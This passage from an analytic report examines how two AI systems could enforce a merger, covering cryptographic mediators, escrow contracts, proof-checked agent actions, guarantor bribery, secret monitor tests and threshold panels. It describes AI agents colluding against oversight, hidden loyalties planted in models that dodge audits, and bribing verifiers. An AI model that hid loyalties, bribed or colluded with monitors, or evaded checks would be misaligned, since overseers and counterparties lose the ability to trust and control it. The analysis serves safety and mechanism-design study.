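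The number of honest participants required depends on the method. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) reviews the main results. Some protocols work no matter how much computing power the cheaters have, as long as fewer than a third of the participants cheat. Others can protect even a single honest participant, but assume certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. That assumption is harder to rely on when the participants may be better mathematicians than the protocol's designers.

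### Replacing a mediator that gives advice

The game of Chicken shows how such a calculation can replace a mediator. Two players each choose whether to dare or back down. They get 4 each if both back down and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

A mediator picks at random among the three outcomes in which at least one player backs down, and privately tells each player only its own move. A player told to back down knows that the other is equally likely to dare or back down, so it expects 2.5 whether it obeys or not. A player told to dare gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. So both follow the advice, and each averages about 3.33. Without private advice, the best fair result is 3 each, which they get by tossing a public coin to decide who dares.

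In 2000 Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proved in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* that two players can do as well without the mediator if they can talk before the game and neither has enough computing power to break the encryption. The players run a protocol that draws a pair of moves at random and shows each player only its own move.

A player who catches the other cheating during the protocol punishes the cheater with the move that limits them to the lowest possible payoff. In Chicken, that move is to dare, which leaves the cheater with at most 1. But daring also risks leaving both players with nothing, so the cheater may not believe the threat. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* offers a version of the protocol that avoids empty threats in some cases. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, showed that in other two-player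 games no cryptographic protocol can avoid them.

Even where the protocol works, it would not get A and B to complete the transfer. The mediator it replaces only gives advice, and each player still makes its own move. Dodis and colleagues stress that cryptography cannot enforce honesty here, because a player caught cheating can still choose whichever move benefits it most. In the worked example, B does better by keeping its resources whatever A does, and no advice can change that. Tennenholtz's delegation mediator solved this by making the players' moves for them.

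Advice is more useful for choices that both sides want to make together. Dai's paperclip and staple makers would merge if the successor tossed a fair coin to decide which goal to serve. A cryptographic protocol can produce a toss that neither can rig.

Abraham and colleagues, building on their 2006 results, worked out how many players a group needs before it can replace an advising mediator. Let n be the number of players. Up to k of them might collude for gain, and up to t more have goals that the others don't know and might be malicious. The last two columns below give the smallest group that works when players cheat only on their own, and when one player's goals are also unknown.

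| What the players have | Condition | Players cheat alone (k = 1, t = 0) | One has unknown goals (k = 1, t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Known goals and a way to punish everyone | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| A broadcast channel | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

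In the last three rows, a player who cheats might still gain a little, but the players can make that gain as small as they like. Where a group is too small, the proofs show that the method fails for some games, not all.

Two merging systems would need cryptography, and each would have to know what the other wanted, which is difficult for systems with alien goals. In some three-player games, the protocol also cannot have a fixed last round, because the threat of punishment would stop working at some point before the end.

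Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results may replace trust in a mediator with trust in the directory that matches each key to its owner. If B could register a false key in A's name, it could take A's place in the protocol.

### Money held by code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update under shared rules. The contract can hold digital money, and no single computer can change what the contract does. A and B could send their money to a contract that forwards everything to the successor's account if both deposits arrive by noon on Friday, and otherwise returns them. For digital money, this contract is a mediator in Tennenholtz's sense.

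*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a similar escrow for AI agents that hire one another. The hiring agent deposits its payment, the other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the job, and the program checks the proof and releases the payment. Xu argues that agents need this because nobody can take them to court. The escrow suits jobs such as calculations, where the result can come with its own proof. But a contract program cannot check for itself whether a truckload of chips has arrived, so it still relies on somebody to report the delivery.

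Sun, Crapis and colleagues write in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that blockchains already coordinate trading programs with millions to billions of dollars at stake. They warn that users and operators can exploit these systems. For example, whoever assembles the next batch of transactions can profit by choosing their order. In a merger, that operator might cancel the deal by holding back B's deposit until after the deadline.

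*VCAP* (Stone, 2026) takes a more conventional approach to payments between AI agents. Stone, who works at SwarmSync.AI, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft. It is not an adopted standard, and it was set to expire in September 2026. Under *VCAP*, an online marketplace holds the buyer's money while a verifier inspects the work. The verifier's signed report then releases or refunds the payment. If no report arrives within a set time, normally 30 minutes, the marketplace keeps holding the money until a person decides what to do with it.

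The marketplace is therefore an ordinary escrow agent with standardized paperwork. The signature shows who sent the report and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. One of the draft's standard checks only looks for an expected phrase on a web page, which is as easy to satisfy as the keyword tests that Pagnia and colleagues warned about. Another option lets the seller vouch for its own work and skip the automatic check.

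### A proof with every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes a system that goes further than paying at the end of a job. The parties write their agreement as precise clauses that must hold at every moment. The AI agent doing the work runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through it. With each action, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the action will comply with the clauses. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong.

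In simplified form, the agent has to prove that

for all s and s′: if View(s) = v, C(s) and D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)

Here v is what the agent can see, and C(s) means that situation s satisfies the clauses. D(i, s, s′) means that action i, started in situation s, could lead to or pass through situation s′. The action must therefore keep the clauses satisfied however it unfolds, from every starting situation the agent cannot rule out. The model D must also cover the action, so an agent cannot get an action approved merely because nobody has described its effects.

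In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent and sets a budget of €2,000. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,000 is safe. No such proof exists for a booking that could cost €1,200, because the total could exceed the budget. The family also requires hotels with a rating of at least 7. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating yet, and it does not have to detect the greed behind the choice. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5, and asking again does not change it. The Airlock also refuses when a fraudulent email persuades the agent to send the family's passport to a stranger, even if it does not detect the fraud.

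Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is hostile. An escrow pays out only after a proof that the agreed goal has been met. If the contract has a deadline, the payment or the refund begins by then. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

The results cover one acting agent under one contract. The researchers leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper, so the theorem does not yet cover a merger in which A and B both act on the deposits. They also have not measured whether agents can find the proofs in time or with reasonable effort. An agent that cannot find a proof cannot act, so even a safe contract may end in a refund.

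Somebody also has to run the Airlock. The operator could be a third party that both sides trust, or any host whose software both sides can check by attestation, though relying on attestation brings back the weaknesses of sealed processors. The Airlock still needs an outsider, but it makes the outsider's job narrower and easier to inspect.

### Trusting the mechanism and trusting its setting

Anyone who relies on such a tool has to trust both its mechanism (the code and the machine work as described) and its setting (everything that connects the mechanism's output to what they care about). Two expensive failures show the difference between the two.

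The DAO was a crowdfunded investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Its code paid out money before it updated the record of what each account held. Attackers used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, and took about $50 million. Ethereum's users then changed the ledger to give investors their money back, which showed that the people who run a blockchain can override a contract on it. In a merger, a party with enough influence over those people might get them to override the contract that holds its rival's deposit.

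Terra, a blockchain project, issued a digital coin called UST that was supposed to stay worth one dollar. No dollars backed UST, but holders could exchange each coin for a dollar's worth of another coin, LUNA. In 2022 they lost confidence and rushed to exchange, LUNA's price collapsed, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared in less than a week. The code worked as written, but UST's value depended on people continuing to want LUNA. If A and B had used UST for their deposits, an escrow program that worked perfectly could still have returned coins worth almost nothing.

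Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, might have prevented the loss at the DAO but would not have saved Terra. Engineers have used formal verification on demanding systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system that has run on unmanned military helicopters.

Even the programs that check proofs contain mistakes. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven ways to make Rocq, a widely used checker, accept a false theorem. Rocq's developers have since fixed these bugs. Lean allows separately written checkers to examine the same proof, so A and B could each bring their own and require both to accept it.

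No checker can verify that a written contract matches what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates and destinations. A merger contract could require the successor to spend 40% of its computing time on B's goal, and the successor could comply while using that time badly. Nobody knows how to turn "pursues this compromise" into a statement that anyone could prove about a large neural network.

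For questions that a formula can't settle, the researchers suggest that the parties agree in advance on an expert, such as a particular AI model with fixed instructions, and treat its verdict as the truth. They admit that someone could write a hotel description to win over the expert. In a merger, the party that designed more of the successor could likewise try to win over the expert. The parties would also be depending on an AI judge again.

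### What code could do in a merger

| Part of the merger | What cryptography or code could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the weights | Compare secret limits and toss a fair coin | A way to catch bluffing |
| Digital money | Hold it, then release or return it by rule | A network that neither party controls, and money that keeps its value |
| Passwords and control keys | Split them so that no holder can act alone | Someone to disable the old ones |
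| Chips, power and buildings | Send a command to a lock or switch | Guards and inspectors on the site |
| Checking the successor | Confirm that it is the approved file | A judge of its goals |
| Hidden copies | Nothing, if they run on other machines | A search, or control of the available hardware |
| Punishing a breach | Take money the program already holds | Force, for everything else |

Without force, code can penalize a breach only by keeping a deposit. In the worked example, a 35-unit deposit would deter B if every breach were caught. If whoever reports breaches catches only 80% of them, the deposit has to rise to 35 ÷ 0.8, or 43.75 of B's 50 units. The whole deposit has to be digital money or something else that the program fully controls. If most of B's wealth is chips and electricity, someone still has to take custody of them or be able to seize them.

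## Who guards the guarantor?

A smart contract can hold digital money, but someone has to take custody of the chips, power supply and buildings, or be strong enough to seize them. That guarantor could then keep the deposits or sell out one party to the other. Both are forms of capture, in which a guarantor serves one party, or itself, because of bribery, pressure, intrusion or bias.

A weaker outside guarantor doesn't help much, because one too weak to rob the parties is probably too weak to punish them. Once an enforcer is strong enough to be credible, capturing it becomes, in Forethought's words, "the highest-stakes game in town".

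### The price of a guarantor

In the worked example, B gets 90 units by betraying A and 55 by completing the merger, so it could offer the guarantor up to 35 to do nothing. A would lose 50 units, so it has more reason to bid, but by then it has only 5 units left to offer.

A guarantor that cares only about payoffs must therefore stand to lose more than 35 units by betraying A. If it would get away with a betrayal half the time, it needs more than 70 at stake. An escrow agent holding both deposits can take all 100 units without being bribed. To be deterred from doing so, it would need more at stake than A and B own between them.

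B would pay even more after defecting. Punishment would cut its holdings from 90 to 10, so B would offer up to 80 to avoid punishment. But this doesn't raise the stake the guarantor needs. A guarantor with 50 units at stake would demand at least 50, which would leave B with 40 at most. B can foresee this and does better by completing the merger.

A corrupt guarantor is more dangerous than an unreliable one. A guarantor that leaves some breaches unpunished can still deter B, because B does not know whether its own breach will be punished. But B knows whether it has bribed the guarantor. If it has, its chance of punishment is zero, and the guarantor's good record only makes A easier to fool. A will not go first if it puts the chance of such a betrayal above 30%.

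### An enforcer with no price

Forethought's answer is the jointly designed, AI-run enforcer described earlier, whose motives could "in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify". This is attractive because an AI system whose only goal was to carry out the agreed terms would have no use for 35 units, whereas nobody can design a human official to be indifferent to money.

But B could try to corrupt the enforcer while the two sides were building it. Suppose B hides a loyalty to itself in the design. If A's inspectors miss it, B eventually gets 90 units. If they find it, A calls off the merger and B gets 40 from conflict. With m as the chance that the inspectors miss it, B gains by trying if

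90m + 40(1 − m) > 55

which means that m is above 0.3. The inspectors must therefore find at least 70% of hidden loyalties to remove the temptation.

Nobody knows whether A and B could detect a secret loyalty in their enforcer. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty in small language models and found that outside audits mostly missed it, although checking the training data helped. A and B would have an advantage over an outside auditor because they could watch the whole training process. But their enforcer would be far more capable than those models, and Forethought accepts that the first deals of this kind would depend on relatively untested mechanisms.

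Joint design might produce an enforcer that nobody can bribe, but that would not make it tamper-proof. B could instead bribe the people or other AI systems that guard, repair and update the enforcer's machines. A would still have to worry about everyone who could alter the enforcer or switch it off.

### Guards who watch each other

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. If every guard needs another guard, no finite number is enough. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) thought Juvenal too pessimistic and described several ways the chain of guards can end.

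One answer is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This works if being watched keeps a guard honest, but it fails if all three agree to share the treasure. If the treasure is 100 units of deposits and they split it equally, each gets about 33. To prevent this, at least one guard must have more than that to lose, or must be honest for some other reason.

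The chain can also end with someone honest. Hurwicz used the word "intervenors" for people whose own standards rule out corruption and who have the power to restrain others. He thought such people exist but are rare, and gave certain judges as an example. Forethought's enforcer would be an artificial intervenor.

His other examples do not need anyone to be unusually honest. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and advanced their own careers through the arrests. Some rules need no guard at all. For example, a device at a parking-lot exit can enforce the rule against unauthorized use by slashing the tires of anyone who breaks it.

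Voters and ambitious officials can restrain a guardian that will need something from them later. A and B are like voters, but once both have made their deposits, a guarantor that has taken the 100 units needs nothing more from them. The slashed tires are closer to what a merger could use. The expiring control keys described earlier would work similarly, as long as the guarantor could not disable the timer.

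Hurwicz also denied that an equilibrium enforces itself. In an equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another permitted move, but a player might still gain from a forbidden one. This applies to Tennenholtz's mediator, because the game didn't include bribing the mediator as a possible move. If B can bribe the mediator for less than 35 units, delegating honestly is no longer B's best move.

### Testing the guarantor in secret

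*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who is too busy to count the till each night, so she hires Bob to count it and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch, he will report mismatches without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to count.

Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself now and then, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid. Airport security managers similarly add images of bombs to the screens that baggage inspectors watch. Police departments have left wallets full of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

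A merger's verifier is in Bob's position, because it may be the only one able to tell whether it has examined a design. Suppose each examination costs it 1 unit, and the parties secretly plant a flaw in one of every ten designs they send. Under Rahman's formula, they pay it 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units, for correctly passing a sound design and 1/0.1, or 10 units, for catching a planted flaw. A verifier that examines every design earns an average of 2 units per design, or 1 after costs. One that passes every design without examining it also earns 1. Raising both payments slightly makes examining designs more profitable than passing them unexamined. If the parties plant a flaw in only one of every hundred designs, the payment for catching it rises to 100 units.

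The scheme needs someone who will keep the promise to pay, enough money to make the payments, and tests that stay secret. A and B could probably supply the money, and they could send many practice designs before the real one. Keeping the tests secret is harder. Rahman acknowledges that the contract does not rule out collusion. The payments can be set so that a worker has no reason to tell the monitor about a test for free, but the monitor could still buy the information. If A and B planted the flaws together, B could give the verifier the list in exchange for its approval of a flaw that favored B. Each party should therefore plant some flaws without telling the other.

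Secret tests are less useful for an escrow agent, because a dishonest one could pass every small test and wait for a deposit worth stealing. To catch such an agent, a test would have to convince it that it held everything the two parties owned.

Testing whether a guarantor takes bribes is more practical. If nine out of ten offers were tests, and the guarantor lost 5 units whenever it accepted a test, accepting an offer of 35 would be worth 0.1 × 35 − 0.9 × 5, or −1 unit on average. A stake of 5 units would therefore be enough to deter a bribe of 35. But this works only if the guarantor can't tell the tests from real offers, and B has good reason to make its real offer look different, for instance by paying in advance.

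### Cheating with an innocent explanation

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are $100 and $80, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the second bid was $99 and collect an extra $19. The winner can't detect the lie, because somebody could have bid $99.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study an organizer that breaks its own rules whenever it would profit and every participant's experience would still have an "innocent explanation". They call an auction credible if such an organizer does best by following the rules. A sealed-bid auction in which winners pay their own bids is credible because the price doesn't depend on anything the winner can't see. An auction with rising bids is also credible under their assumptions, because an auctioneer who invents a bid may drive the real bidder away. They quote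 a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

Laboratory evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, let human sellers decide the outcome of an auction and keep the revenue. The sellers often broke the rules and overcharged the winner. Bidders seem to have partly expected the cheating, since most bids were lower than they should have been with an honest seller but higher than in an auction where winners pay their own bids.

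A go-between in a merger would have similar opportunities. Suppose B tells the go-between in confidence that it would accept 40% of the successor's goals. The go-between could sell this information to A, which would then insist on 60% for itself. B would see nothing suspicious, since A might simply have bargained hard. Sun and colleagues warn that a mediator vouching for AI agents' internal settings could also take bribes to misreport them. It would run no risk, because no single agent could prove that it had cheated.

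Openness removes many of these opportunities. Akbarpour and Li point out that the problem becomes trivial if all bidders announce their bids publicly and simultaneously. In a merger, the verifier could send every report and its evidence to both parties at the same time. The parties' limits have to stay private, so a go-between that forgets them would be better for that part. Schlegel and Sun observe that an auctioneer that could prove it had forgotten the losing bids could not exploit them, although the proof would depend on sealed hardware.

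All of this assumes that the organizer fears detection. An auction house could lose customers if it were caught cheating, but an escrow agent in a one-off merger could keep both deposits without needing an innocent explanation. The theory is therefore more useful for bargaining and inspection than for custody.

### Bonds, fees and reputation

The parties could ask the guarantor for a bond, a deposit of its own that it would forfeit if it betrayed either of them. In the example, the bond would have to be more than 35 units for a guarantor and more than 100 for an escrow agent holding both deposits. But somebody has to hold the bond, and A and B are poor choices because either could invent a betrayal to claim it. Any other holder of 100 units would be as tempted to keep them as the first agent was.

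A fee payable only on completion would also give the guarantor something to lose, but it cannot do the whole job. Suppose A promises x units and B promises y. The guarantor would lose x + y by selling out. B, however, would now gain 35 + y by defecting, because the fee has made completion less attractive to it. The fee outweighs the largest possible bribe only if

x + y > 35 + y

so x must be more than 35. B's share of the fee cancels out, and A gains only 15 units from the merger, so it would never pay that much. Even if A gave up nearly all its gain, the guarantor would still need a bond of more than 20.

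Future business could replace a bond. If A and B each pay a fee of 5, B can offer a bribe of up to 40. The guarantor will refuse if it expects to earn more than that in fees by staying honest, which would take more than four such mergers, including this one. An escrow agent tempted by 100 units would need to expect more than ten mergers.

But every merger leaves the guarantor with one fewer customer. Twenty systems can merge at most 19 times, and in the last merger the guarantor has no future business to protect. If the last two systems foresee this and refuse to use the guarantor, the previous merger becomes its last, and the same reasoning applies. This assumes that everyone knows how many systems are left and thinks that far ahead. Still, it gives some reason to take seriously Dai's old question about who could be the third party once only two systems remained.

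Reputation has not been fully reassuring in practice either. Sun and colleagues cite antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a reminder that a single powerful organizer is risky, even when it has a long-term reputation to protect. They also warn that monitoring and penalties are not enough where payoffs are occasionally enormous. A guarantor whose bond is large enough to deter cheating on ordinary deals might wait to cheat on an exceptionally valuable one, and a merger would probably be that valuable.

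### Smaller and shorter mandates

It may be easier to reduce what the guarantor can steal than to increase what it can lose. If A and B each hand over their resources in ten portions of 5 units, and the guarantor passes each pair of portions to the successor before taking the next, it never holds more than 10 units. A bond of a little over 10 would be enough to deter theft. This works only if the successor can defend what it has received so far, and it doesn't work for assets that cannot be divided.

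The parties could also keep a switch that disables the deposited chips only if both of them use it. If the agent stole the deposits for itself, A and B would both want to use the switch, so the agent would have less to gain. The switch would not help if B bribed the agent, because B would refuse to use it.

A short term of office is another way to limit the damage. In *Monitoring with career concerns*, Marinovic and Szydlowski (2022) model a monitor whose ability is uncertain and costly to maintain. In their model, monitors that serve for a long time accept bribes to hide evidence, and term limits give the monitored agent less reason to shirk. The model is about continuing supervision, so it applies more to a guarantor that stays for years to protect a young successor than to one that oversees a quick transfer.

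An end date may cause a deal to unravel early because, as Forethought notes, two powers that know the deal is about to expire may each race for a stronger bargaining position. If a guarantor's protection ended on Friday, B could stall the merger until Saturday and then attack. Escrow is safer here because the program can return both deposits on Friday if the merger is incomplete, so B gains little by waiting. A guarantor should stay until the successor can defend itself. Someone else should decide when that is, since a guarantor that enjoys its power will find reasons to stay.

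### Panels and shared faults

The parties could divide the guarantor's power among several members with a threshold scheme. Suppose a panel of five holds the deposits, any three members can release them, and each member has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are corrupt is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but makes it easier for corrupt members to block an honest release. The last column below shows how much A loses on average compared with a successful merger, if corrupt members steal when they can and otherwise block. Theft costs A 50 units. A blocked release costs it 15, because it gets its deposit back and returns to conflict.

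| Signatures needed | Chance that enough are corrupt to steal | Chance that enough are corrupt to block | A's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 20.5 |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% | 4.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% | 1.2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 6.1 |

A threshold of three out of five signatures works best here. Requiring all five almost rules out theft, but any one member can then stop the merger or demand payment for its signature.

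These figures depend heavily on the members being independent. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared fault that corrupts every member, the chance of theft with three signatures rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. Adding members hardly helps, since a panel of nine that needed five signatures would cut the risk from independent corruption to about 0.09% but still leave the total at about 5.1%.

Five copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a message that fools one will probably fool the rest. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses if they learned from much of the same text. Even unrelated programs share a weakness if they all run on sealed processors from one manufacturer, whose master key could certify a fake chip. Members might also cooperate when they are supposed to be separate. The research organization METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI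 agents had communicated and coordinated with one another during an attack on outside computers.

Even so, 5.8% is far below the 30% that A can tolerate. If nothing else could go wrong, A would go first as long as the chance of a shared fault was below about 29%. So the panel's members do not have to be perfectly independent of each other, although nobody knows how to estimate this chance for AI systems that do not exist yet.

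Bribery is harder to fit into the calculation because it is also a shared cause. B can make the same offer to every member and needs to bribe only three of the five. With 35 units to spend, it can offer three members about 11.7 each. B will choose the cheapest three, so every member must have more than that at stake, and the five bonds must total more than 58 units. A panel therefore requires a smaller bond from each member than the 35 units a single guarantor needed, but a larger total.

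B might pay much less if the members are penalized as a group. Suppose each loses 10 units whenever the panel betrays A, however that member voted. B offers each member 11 units for a decisive vote in B's favor and 0.1 units for a vote in B's favor that isn't decisive. After the penalty, a member with a decisive vote gains 1 unit by siding with B. Any other member can't change the result, so it gains 0.1 units by siding with B. All five therefore side with B, no single vote is decisive, and B pays half a unit in total.

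The parties can prevent this by penalizing only the members who voted for the betrayal. That would require a record of the votes, which B could also use to check that it got what it paid for. One compromise is to seal the record and open it only after a complaint, but then somebody has to guard it.

It also helps to choose members that B would have to corrupt in different ways. A panel might include one verifier appointed by A, one appointed by B, a human institution and two AI systems from unrelated developers. B's own appointee would probably side with B, so B would need only two more votes. If each of the other four has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are is about 5.2%. Requiring four signatures would cut this to about 0.4%, but B's appointee could then block the release with just one ally. That might be acceptable if the deposits went back to their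 owners at the deadline, because B could stop the merger but not profit from A's deposit.
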